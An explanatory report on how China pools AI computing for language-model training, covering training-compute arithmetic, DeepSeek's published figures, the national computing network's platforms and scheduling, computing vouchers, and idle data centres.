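# Shared computing clusters for training language models in China: pooled compute, domestic chips and their effect on model development

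## What does training a large model require, and why does China pool its computing?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. It stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest current models have more than a trillion of them. During training, software feeds the network trillions of tokens and corrects the parameters a little after each batch. The arithmetic is simple, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips and run them for weeks or months.

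China has a large stock of AI chips, but they are spread across many owners and locations, and US rules have restricted its access to the best foreign chips since 2022. The government is linking data centres into a national computing network, while companies are building single clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, using a growing share of Chinese-designed chips. How much either effort helps developers train better models depends on what hardware training requires.

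### The hardware

An accelerator, or AI chip (Chinese sources often count "cards"), is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs are the best-known kinds in China. Makers rate an accelerator by how many operations it can perform per second at a given precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit rating of just under 1 PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second). *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the figure of 989.4 trillion operations per second. The chip's 8-bit rating is about twice as high, so a total in PFLOPS, or in EFLOPS (10¹⁸), is hard to interpret without knowing the precision.

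Using fewer bits per number saves memory and time but makes rounding coarser. The resulting loss of accuracy can be small. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the Chinese company DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it to train its main model, and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

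High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. The developer must split the model over more accelerators if the HBM is too small, and the processor idles if the memory is too slow. According to Zhao and colleagues, models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while HBM capacity grows by under 50%.

The interconnect is the network that joins accelerators, and it has at least two tiers. On the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia cut down to comply with US export rules, the links inside an eight-chip server carry about 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, and the network card that connects each chip to other servers carries 50. Nvidia had reduced the links inside the server from a two-way total of 900 gigabytes per second to 400, and DeepSeek's engineers designed parts of their model around the lower bandwidth.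 For instance, the model sends each token to at most four servers per layer.

### One training step

Training repeats the same step many times. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the software uses the prediction errors to compute a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and strength of its adjustment. The chips then exchange and combine their gradients and update the parameters, so that every copy of the model starts the next step identical. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro read at most 94.4 million tokens per step and 33 trillion in all. At that rate, training took at least about 350,000 steps.

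A single chip doesn't have enough memory to train a large model. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and training also needs memory for gradients. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips in several ways at once. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different text. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each of these divisions requires chips to wait for one another's results, so the slowest part limits the speed of the whole system.

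Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured how much slow workers delay training on a cluster at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They took records of 3,079 pre-training jobs from the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast each job would have run if every worker had kept pace. Slow workers had delayed 42.5% of the jobs by 10% or more, and in the worst cases wasted 45% of the resources assigned to a job. The usual causes were an uneven division of layers between chips, texts of unequal length, and pauses while the software cleared its memory. Broken machines explained little of the delay. Larger jobs were not visibly more affected than smaller ones, which is mildly encouraging for builders of very large clusters, though only 3.6% of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more.

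*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the open internet, lists the assumptions of conventional training: delays of a few microseconds between devices, hundreds of gigabits per second of bandwidth, identical accelerators, and a stable set of machines under one operator.

### How much computing, and for how long

A simple formula gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, the total number of operations. N is the number of active parameters, those used to process any one token, and D is the number of training tokens. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of the Earth's surface, derives the factor of 6 for a single layer. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four more because it involves two products of the same size, one for the gradient with respect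 to the layer's inputs and one for the gradient with respect to its parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the same count.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models, which is 12% higher than the formula's result for the smallest model and 20% higher for the largest. Errors of that size hardly matter when the other inputs are uncertain by a factor of two.

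The distinction between active and total parameters matters because most large Chinese models now use a mixture of experts (MoE), a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token.

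The saving requires more communication, since each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for how much bandwidth a machine needs to finish this communication while it computes. For the Pro model, one gigabyte per second of interconnect bandwidth is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, so an accelerator that sustained 1 PFLOPS would need about 160 gigabytes per second. With less bandwidth the chip would be idle part of the time, though adding more would help little.

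A second formula turns compute into time:

T = C ÷ (n × S × U)

T is the training time in seconds, n the number of chips, S the rated speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with less communication, uses the same arithmetic. Utilisation here means model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. Engineers measure it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the combined rated speed of all the chips. Chinese officials and journalists also use "utilisation" for a different measure, the share of a data centre's chips that are in use.

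Training a small model with 10 billion parameters, all of them active, on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², operations. A thousand chips rated at 1 PFLOPS each and running at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, so the run takes 150,000 seconds, a little under 42 hours.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800s. From these figures, the formulas give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 54 days of pre-training, which the company reports as "less than two months". A single H800 would have taken about 300 years. The report does not give the utilisation, but it works out at about 35% of the chip's 16-bit rating. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit rating.

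Most published figures have the same ambiguity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming for a ratio above 40%. DeepSeek's run falls just short of that target by the 16-bit calculation and reaches less than half of it by the 8-bit one. Sparse models, newer chips and lower precision all reduce the ratio, even when the run finishes sooner.

The formulas also show why developers want clusters of 10,000 chips or more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 chips of 1 PFLOPS at 35% utilisation would finish in roughly a month. The largest training runs anywhere probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same cluster about eleven months. Ten times as many chips would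 cut that to about a month only if utilisation held steady. Utilisation tends to fall as a job grows, because more chips mean more communication and more ways for the work to be uneven.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

All of this describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Post-training comes next. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good attempts. Inference means running the finished model to answer users.

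The balance between pre-training and post-training has shifted quickly. Post-training took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, under 0.2%. Two years later, the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300s for a new MoE model. That is about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout, and the GB300 is far faster than the chips DeepSeek used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use.

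Reinforcement learning is, at least in principle, far better suited than pre-training to pooling computers that are far apart. Much of it consists of the model generating attempts, which is inference, and two copies of a model that answer separate questions have no gradients to exchange.

### Three meanings of "pooled"

Chinese officials, companies and engineers use the word "pooling" for at least three arrangements, and they run into different limits.

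One form of pooling is a shared cluster, where many people use a large group of accelerators in one place. The ByteDance machine that Lin and colleagues studied is of this type. Several teams submit jobs, and the scheduler gives each job its own GPUs, all of the same model and as close together in the network as possible. But the free GPUs may be far apart, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that random placement on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

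A scheduling platform connects many clusters and sends each whole job to one of them. The user sees a single service, but all the chips working on a job are at the same site, so the slow links between cities carry only the data going in and the results coming out. The platform needs reliable information about which chips are free, and software that runs on whatever chips the chosen site has. A job can be no larger than the biggest cluster can handle, so ten clusters of 1,000 chips can run ten medium-sized jobs at once but not one job that needs 10,000 chips.

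Only a multi-site run, a single training job spread over several data centres, could do that, and the distance between sites affects every step. Suppose that two sites each hold a copy of the 10-billion-parameter model above and that each step covers 10 million tokens. Computing one step takes 1.5 seconds. The gradients, at two bytes each, fill 20 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line between the sites needs 16 seconds to send them once. Faster lines and better methods narrow the gap between computing time and sending time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI used more than one data centre for GPT-4.5, as did Google for Gemini 1.5, but neither company has published the distances. The Chinese evidence comes from a much smaller system, tested in *GeoPipe* (2025), with 64 Ascend chips in three data centres.

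Officials sometimes use "pooling" to mean less than any of these. In July 2026 Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said the nationwide "pooling" of computing resources was about 70% complete. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that he was describing a database, updated in real time, that lists about 70% of the country's computing resources. The next stage is to coordinate tasks across these resources.

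### Why China pools

One reason China pools its computing is that advanced chips are scarce. In *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces*, Feng discusses the early network in the context of China's shrinking access to these chips under US restrictions. The shortage also affects individual companies. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand.

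At the same time, many chips stood unused. Local governments had backed thousands of data centres in a building boom that began in 2022, often without a customer in view and with different mixtures of Nvidia and Chinese chips, as Reuters reported in the Malay Mail (2025). Some idle centres were too small for mainstream demand or too far from the big cities, an HSBC analyst said in The Star's *Tech war* (2024). A common platform is partly an attempt to find users for the unused chips.

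China also pools computing because demand is concentrated in the eastern provinces, where building is expensive, while the west has land and cheap energy. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by China's industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, therefore called for platforms that could schedule work across regions and different kinds of hardware. Training suits this arrangement better than most uses of computing because it tolerates delay. In *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026), the standards official Zhang Xianghong compares remote surgery to an ambulance that needs the emergency lane, but says large-model training "can wait in line". A developer in Shanghai loses little by training a model in Inner Mongolia, as long as the whole run fits there.

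## How does the national computing network pool machines?

China's national computing network (officially the national integrated computing power network) connects data centres that many owners built and still run. It pools them mainly by scheduling whole jobs. Planners first dealt with where to put the data centres, then with the lines between them, and only recently with the standards and software that let one company's job run on another's machines. By spring 2026 officials could monitor nearly three quarters of the country's AI computing capacity. But at the end of 2025, by a generous count, owners had registered only about a tenth of it on the platforms meant to place jobs.

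### From "East Data, West Computing" to the "six networks"

In early 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, and several ministries launched "East Data, West Computing" by approving eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters. Four of the hubs cover the regions around Beijing, around Shanghai, around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and around Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Tianyi Cloud (天翼云, 2022), the cloud arm of the state operator China Telecom, compared the project to the state's earlier schemes for moving water, gas and electricity across the country. It planned to use the hubs for ordinary cloud work, keeping video and e-commerce near big cities and using its Inner Mongolia and Guizhou sites for backup and offline analysis.

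The October 2023 action plan from MIIT and its partners placed more emphasis on connections, limiting the delay between important facilities to 1 millisecond within a city and 5 milliseconds in the hubs. It also proposed a single system for identifying computing resources and checking users' identities, with trials on ministry and provincial platforms. Soon after, five government bodies, including the NDRC and MIIT, made a "national integrated computing power network" the goal of the whole project.

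In May 2025 MIIT then published *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for interconnecting computing resources, which calls for connecting them first and forming a network afterwards. By 2026, the ministry wanted a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules, and connections to the public capacity of China's leading computing companies. By 2028, it wanted public computing resources across the country to connect in a standard way.

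The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes the national computing network among its goals. In April 2026 a top-level decision made it one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground city pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A Guiyang Daily feature, *织就算力一张网* (2026), describes this as a promotion from a supporting facility for one industry to infrastructure as important as water and electricity. In it, Yu Xiaoyu of the Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research calls the network's construction highly market-driven. Thousands of separate organisations own the machines and decide whom to serve, which makes the network different from a water system.

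Officials now summarise the layout as "8+10+3", for the eight hubs and ten clusters of 2022 and three newer zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. Xinhua does not name the three zones. Officially, a "cluster" is a district with many data centres, so it may contain dozens of clusters in the engineering sense of chips on one fast network. The eight hubs hold more than 80% of China's AI capacity. In September 2026 MIIT added its own five-year plan for communications. According to China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026), the plan divides the network into hub facilities, regional facilities and edge facilities, which are small sites close to users.

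### Which body runs which layer

The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, leads the work on the layout and monitoring. Its head, Liu Liehong, listed nationwide monitoring and dispatch of computing among the priorities at a conference that CGTN (2026) covered in April. The monitoring runs on a test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. A national committee on data standards, TC609, writes technical rules for the network, and Wang and Wu report that it has released nine documents.

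MIIT, which regulates telecommunications, is building its own structure, called "1+M+N". The 1 is a national service platform that issues identifiers and monitors the system. M stands for regional nodes, which gather capacity from different owners in their area. N stands for nodes that serve particular industries, and these are, for now, mainly for telecom operators and cloud companies that already have data centres across the country. The ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), led the design and explains it in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on the architecture of a "computing internet".

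Each node is a set of software systems run by a company or consortium. The ministry's construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, specifies six systems: a service centre where customers register and trade, and systems for managing identifiers, connecting suppliers, selecting capacity, monitoring operations and maintaining security. MIIT has named 17 regional nodes. In Guizhou, the local branches of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom will operate the node with the provincial grid company, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026).

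The two structures overlap. MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions by the end of 2026, as Li (2026) reports in the Securities Daily, although the platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory already monitored most of the country's AI capacity. Shanghai has both a monitoring and scheduling platform and an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta. The authorities there at least cooperate. The Shanghai Data Bureau and the city's communications regulator issued a single call for partners for both platforms, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026). Suppliers must connect to the platforms, report the type and amount of their capacity, and promise stable service.

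Several other networks developed outside these structures. The National Supercomputing Internet has its core node in Zhengzhou, with tens of thousands of domestic accelerators. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the Henan subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told the Guiyang Daily that the node sells computing directly and also connects to the national scheduling system. China Telecom's Xirang platform and China Mobile's "computing network brain" manage the operators' own data centres and take in spare capacity from other owners. Many provinces and cities also have scheduling platforms. CAICT calls the operators' networks "strips" and the regional ones "blocks", and says their interfaces do not match. In its 2025 plan, MIIT asks the supercomputing network and the local and company platforms to adopt common standards, which would avoid the need to replace them.

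### The path of a job

A second CAICT report on AI computing services, *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), gives an example of what the network is for. A start-up from the incubator of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology needed to train a large model, and Shenzhen's city platform arranged capacity for it in Guizhou, some 800 kilometres away. CAICT divides such a transaction into four stages, in which the platform identifies the task, matches it with capacity, moves the data and runs the job. Registration must take place before these stages, and billing follows them.

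The owner of a data centre registers by obtaining an identifier from the national platform through its local node. The identifier records the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. CAICT likens it to a web address, and it can point to a city, a server or a single chip. A gateway at the data centre then sends status reports to the platform and translates requests coming from it.

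The interface document of Xiamen's computing scheduling platform (厦门市算力调度服务平台, 2025) shows what such reports contain. For every accelerator, the centre gives an ID, the server, the brand, the model and the rated speed, using the highest figure if the maker quotes a range. It also reports its customers, its sold and unsold capacity, and hourly readings of the load on each customer's chips. In this document, "GPU usage rate" means the share of capacity leased out, so a centre with 100 PFLOPS that has leased out 50 reports 50%, whether or not its customers are running anything.

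Registration is slow because China has so many suppliers. CAICT counts more than 7,000 owners of computing capacity in the country, with different technical systems and interfaces. A platform has to adapt to each owner's system or persuade the owner to change it.

Next, the job is described and matched to available machines. In CAICT's design, the customer's request becomes a structured file that lists the processors, memory and type of chip the job needs, where the data is and any location preferences. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told Wang and Wu that the platform has to place tasks "according to urgency, budgets, and chip requirements". Hubei's platform lets customers submit a training job directly and choose whether to favour cost, time, security, network delay or renewable power. The Shenzhen platform compares offers from more than 130 pools of capacity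 around the country.

The standard description of computing resources can omit what matters most for training, which limits how well the platform can match jobs to machines. Xiamen's format, for example, has no field for the speed of the network between servers. A thousand free accelerators could therefore be one cluster ready for a large training run, or 125 eight-chip servers with ordinary network connections, which would be fine for answering users' questions but nearly useless for pre-training. A customer with a large job would still have to ask the data centre.

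Moving the data is probably the easiest stage for language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would fill about 132 terabytes at four bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry them in about 29 hours. The finished model could be sent back in under an hour. Network delay hardly matters for these transfers, and CAICT reports that it is already no more than about 20 milliseconds between the hubs. Transfers are harder for video archives, which are much larger, and for customers who want to start within minutes. They also face legal and commercial obstacles, since the data leaves its owner's premises and may pass through several companies. MIIT told those companies in its 2025 plan to define more clearly who is responsible for security at each point.

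The job arrives as a package of code, supporting libraries and settings, and the data centre's scheduler puts it in a queue. The most serious problem arises at this point if the developer wrote the software for a different kind of chip. A training program is built from operators, such as matrix multiplication, and each operator needs code that suits the particular chip. Most developers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. On another company's accelerator, some operators may be missing, slow or slightly different in their rounding, so engineers must replace them, tune them and check that the model still learns properly. According to CAICT's services report, companies that move a model from one maker's chips to another's often face huge costs for rewriting and adapting code.

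A customer can avoid adapting a program to a different chip by asking for the kind it already runs on, but then most of the national pool cannot be used for the job. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory says that using computing should be as convenient as using electricity, but a program for Nvidia chips cannot simply move to Huawei's the way an appliance can run on power from any station. For training, the network is in effect several smaller pools, one for each family of chips. Xiamen's reporting format reflects this division by requiring centres to state how much Nvidia and how much domestic capacity each customer uses.

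Engineers are trying to hide the differences between chips behind a common layer of software. CAICT describes work on a framework compatible with CUDA and with OpenCL, an open standard for programming different processors. *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, MIIT's list of technical tasks for which companies and institutes could compete, includes related problems. One is to manage and schedule jobs across regions and different kinds of chips. Another is to build a platform for trillion-parameter models that supports several types of hardware through one programming interface. The platform must keep a run on 10,000 accelerators stable for at least 30 days and spend at least 95% of that time on effective training. The deadline was 2026, so the ministry still regarded the platform as a development project when it drew up the list.

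Computing also has no natural billing unit. Providers usually bill by the card-hour, which is one accelerator used for one hour, though they charge for AI applications by the token and for data transfers by bandwidth. A card-hour on a fast chip is worth several on a slow one, so the cloud company 九章云极 sells computing by the "degree", a play on the Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour. Its chairman, Fang Lei, explained the unit to Wang and Yang (2026) in *九章云极董事长方磊：从一度电到“一度算力”*. One degree is an hour of computing at 312 trillion operations per second, and customers pay for what they consume. By rated speed, an hour on an Nvidia H100 would be about 3.2 degrees, and an hour on the Huawei Atlas 300T Pro in Xiamen's sample data about 0.9. The unit makes prices easier to compare, but the chips are still not interchangeable, because rated speed is a poor guide to how fast a given model will train.

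When the customer, the platform and the data centre belong to different companies, someone also has to divide the payment. CAICT reports that platforms in four regions, including the Yangtze River Delta and Chengdu-Chongqing, have tested settling payments between providers.

### What "connected" means

According to CGTN, China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision at the end of March 2026, and a national "monitoring and dispatch platform" had connected 1.37 million of that, or about 72%. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) also describes a "monitoring and distribution platform" connected to approximately 70%. Being connected does not necessarily mean that the platform can send jobs to all of that capacity.

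Deng Qing, who directs the computing network ecosystem at Peng Cheng Laboratory, told Wang and Wu that the monitoring system serves as "the eyes of the computing power network". It covers the ten official clusters and some places outside the hubs, and it supplies data on where capacity is, how busy it is and how well its owners use it. Deng called this a prerequisite for efficient scheduling. This fits Gao Wen's description of the 70% as a database, so the 72% is the share that officials can observe. Neither CGTN nor Wang and Wu give a figure for how much of that share is open to jobs from the platform.

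Other systems give a rough idea of the schedulable part.

| System | Capacity connected | Date | What the connection allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system at Peng Cheng Laboratory | 1,370 EFLOPS | March 2026 | Observing location, load and utilisation |
| MIIT's national service platform | 117 EFLOPS | December 2025 | Finding registered capacity and matching it with demand |
| Telecom operators' test networks | Over 60 EFLOPS | About the end of 2025 | Selling computing and running jobs |
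| China Mobile in Sichuan | Over 0.54 EFLOPS | By April 2026 | Monitoring all of it; ordering and cancelling only in the public cloud |

China's total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The 117 EFLOPS from 136 providers on MIIT's platform would be about 7% of that. Adding the operators' 60 EFLOPS brings the share to 11%, if none of it appears in both figures. Even this may be too high, because CAICT does not state the numerical precision behind either figure or separate AI chips from ordinary processors, and registered capacity may already be in use.

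A platform can register a machine without being able to schedule work on it, as a project in Sichuan shows. China Mobile connected its capacity to the regional platform there in stages. In "shallow access", the company labelled its capacity and installed a gateway so that the platform could monitor it. "Deep access" let the platform open and cancel services on the company's public cloud. The partners then put more than 20 standard configurations on sale, and over ten customers, including a logistics company, ordered online. All 540 PFLOPS in the project went through the first stage, but CAICT does not say how much reached the second. That total is less than a thousandth of the capacity that Peng Cheng Laboratory monitors.

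Use of the operators' test networks also looks small compared with their capacity. CAICT reports over 7 million users and a cumulative total of over 16 million card-hours, less than six times what DeepSeek-V3's training took. If the networks' 60 EFLOPS came entirely from chips rated at 1 PFLOPS, they could supply 16 million card-hours in 11 days. If the chips were slower, there would be more of them, and they would reach that total even sooner. The count may leave out customers who rent whole servers by the month, so this comparison is only suggestive.

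Local governments publish much larger "schedulable" figures, but adding them up would count some machines several times. Wang Mingming, on a newspaper page headed *河北综合算力指数连续两年稳居全国第一*, puts the total capacity of the port city of Qingdao at about 8,283 PFLOPS and the capacity its platform can schedule at over 33,000. Most of that schedulable capacity must be outside Qingdao, and other cities' platforms may list it too. The Chongqing government office's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100,000 PFLOPS of schedulable AI capacity by 2027 and includes support for a computing base in Xinjiang.

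There is some evidence that the pools have become busier. Cao says that scheduling across centres raised utilisation on the supercomputing network from under 50% to full load, though he works for a company with an interest in the project and the feature gives no dates or measurements. CAICT credits Guizhou's platform with more than 10 billion yuan of computing transactions in 2024. A platform can reach that sort of turnover without dispatching any jobs, by acting as a broker and introducing customers who then lease a cluster for a year. A broker may be just as useful to a developer who needs thousands of chips for two months.

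The number of suppliers is rising. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, reported over 100 providers in July 2025, and Xinhua reported over 200 on a "national computing service platform" in September 2026. If these are the same platform under two English names, its provider count has roughly doubled in a little over a year, but it still includes under 3% of the 7,000 owners. CAICT itself wrote in January 2026 that the computing internet was at an early stage and that China had no nationwide service for finding and scheduling capacity.

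Some of the gap between observed and schedulable capacity will remain even if the technical work succeeds. MIIT's targets for 2028 cover "public" computing resources, which in practice means capacity that owners offer to outsiders. A company that trains models on its own cluster already has a scheduler and a queue of internal jobs, so it may have no reason to give outsiders access even if it reports its load to the government every day.

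## Who gets to use the shared capacity, and how much of it stands idle?

Most known customers of the public platforms run jobs far smaller than training a leading model. The biggest developers mainly use clusters they own or rent privately. Much of the capacity that stood idle in 2024 and 2025 was of little use to them, so China could run short of computing in 2026 while some data centres still had unused chips.

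### The platforms' customers

At the end of July 2025, MIIT's national service platform had just over 1,000 registered enterprise users, according to Zhu. By September 2026, Xinhua counted more than 10,000, along with over 2,000 computing products and more than 300 large models on the platform's marketplace. If both counts describe the same platform, users grew tenfold while providers only doubled.

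A registered company may never have bought anything. Neither count shows how many customers are active, how many card-hours they used or what share of those hours went to training. Some customers probably use only one of the 300 finished models, which is inference rather than training. Both counts also cover only enterprises, so they omit universities and state laboratories.

The few customers that officials and journalists describe are mostly small. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma Si, 2025) reports that a Beijing healthcare company ran an AI task on machines in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, when buying and maintaining servers would typically have cost over 2 million. This comparison overstates the saving, because the company could have used its own servers for years. The price of an ordinary cloud service would be a fairer benchmark. The job was also small. At the 18 yuan that 九章云极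 charges for a "degree" of computing, 10,000 yuan would pay for about 175 hours on a single H100, and DeepSeek-V3's training took about 16,000 times as many GPU-hours.

Local industry and public services use pooled capacity mainly for inference and data processing. A hospital in Jingzhou sends CT scans through China Mobile's Hubei network and gets a preliminary analysis in under ten seconds, according to People's Daily (人民日报, 2026). The network combines the operator's small sites with other owners' idle machines, and AI start-ups also rent capacity from it. In the mountains of western Hubei, the Lichuan AI Computing Center serves tourism businesses, government offices and a neighboring satellite ground station, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Such customers need a nearby site and quick results, and a few dozen chips may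 be enough.

Students are among the smallest buyers of computing capacity. Fang Lei of 九章云极 told Wang and Yang of the China Securities Journal that many of his customers are undergraduates and graduate students who spend a few hundred yuan to learn how to build a model.

### Who pays, and how much

Customers usually either rent whole servers for a fixed period or pay for what they use. Around Beijing, the monthly rent of an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). If the server holds the usual eight chips, the November price is about 16 yuan per chip per hour. An H100-hour would cost about 57 yuan if the customer paid for use by the "degree", a unit of computing.

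Paying by use is therefore cheaper only for customers whose chips would otherwise stand idle most of the time. The break-even point was about 20% use at the June rent and 29% at the November rent. Fang, who sells the product, says that most customers other than makers of foundation models rarely use their GPUs more than 20% of the time for any one line of business. He says some of his smaller customers spent about 2 million yuan a year paying by the degree, while traditional rental would have required contracts worth tens of millions. A developer that trains around the clock would pay several times as much by use as it would in rent.

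Many cities subsidise customers with computing vouchers. Under Shenzhen's 2025 guide for applicants, companies, universities and research institutes are eligible for its "training vouchers" if they spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on rented AI computing. A voucher covers up to 50% of a contract, or 60% for a company less than a year old, and each applicant can receive at most 10 million yuan a year. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning qualify, as does the inference needed to check a model during training.

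Suppose an established Shenzhen company signs a contract for 12 million yuan. Under the city's 2026 redemption rules, the company pays 6 million, and the provider redeems a voucher with the city for the other 6 million after completing the work. The two companies cannot have ownership ties, which makes it harder to claim the subsidy with a fake customer. The voucher is capped at 10 million yuan, so it would cover only a third of a 30 million yuan contract.

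The cap is generous for a small developer. The largest contract on which the city pays half, 20 million yuan, would rent about 140 H100s for a year at November prices. But DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours would cost about 46 million yuan at the same rate, and a voucher would cover only 22% of that. Shenzhen has raised the cap considerably. Under the 2024 guide from the city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2024), small and medium-sized companies could receive 3 million yuan a year and larger ones 2 million.

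Other cities offer similar terms with different budgets. In March 2025 Zhuhai's draft AI and robotics measures proposed the same 50% and 60% rates and the same cap, with a total of up to 500 million yuan, enough for 50 companies at the maximum. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and one of China's largest computing centres, sets aside 50 million yuan a year (Lian 廉, 2026), enough for five awards of Shenzhen's maximum size.

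These schemes can work against the national "East Data, West Computing" plan, because richer cities can attract customers the plan was supposed to send west. Zhuhai's draft limits vouchers to computing bought through the city's own platform. Shenzhen accepts only providers registered with the city, which must have a base there and at least 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit capacity, according to its guide for providers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu have offered better terms than western cities such as Kunming.

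Governments also subsidise the data centres directly. The Strategist reports that from November 2025, centres that used domestic chips could receive subsidies covering up to half of their electricity costs. The subsidy offsets the cost of the extra power that less efficient chips consume, and customers benefit only if the centre lowers its prices.

### The idle centres of 2024 and 2025

Reports of unused AI data centres were already common in 2024. That September, Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* summarised investigations in which Chinese media blamed overbuilding, overestimated demand and operators who lacked the skills to run complex AI work. Some centres had closed. Local and central government announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions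 of dollars building far too many data centers*.

The utilisation figures from this period vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In November 2026 Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, distinguished three rates in Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*: the share of chips installed in racks, the share allocated to customers and the share doing productive work. A centre can have most of its chips installed and allocated while few of them do productive work.

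Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused. Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review repeated the figure in an investigation that AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises. Reuters obtained a similar estimate from four unnamed sources. Xia Lixue, chief executive of Infinigence, which sells software for pooling different kinds of chips, gave a much lower estimate of idle capacity.

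| Figure | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% in use | Ordinary processors (CPUs) in privately held servers | State Information Centre, in The Star, October 2024 |
| Up to 80% unused | Newly built computing resources | Chinese media, in AIwire, March 2025 |
| 20–30% in use | Data centres from the building boom | Four sources of Reuters, in the Malay Mail, July 2025 |
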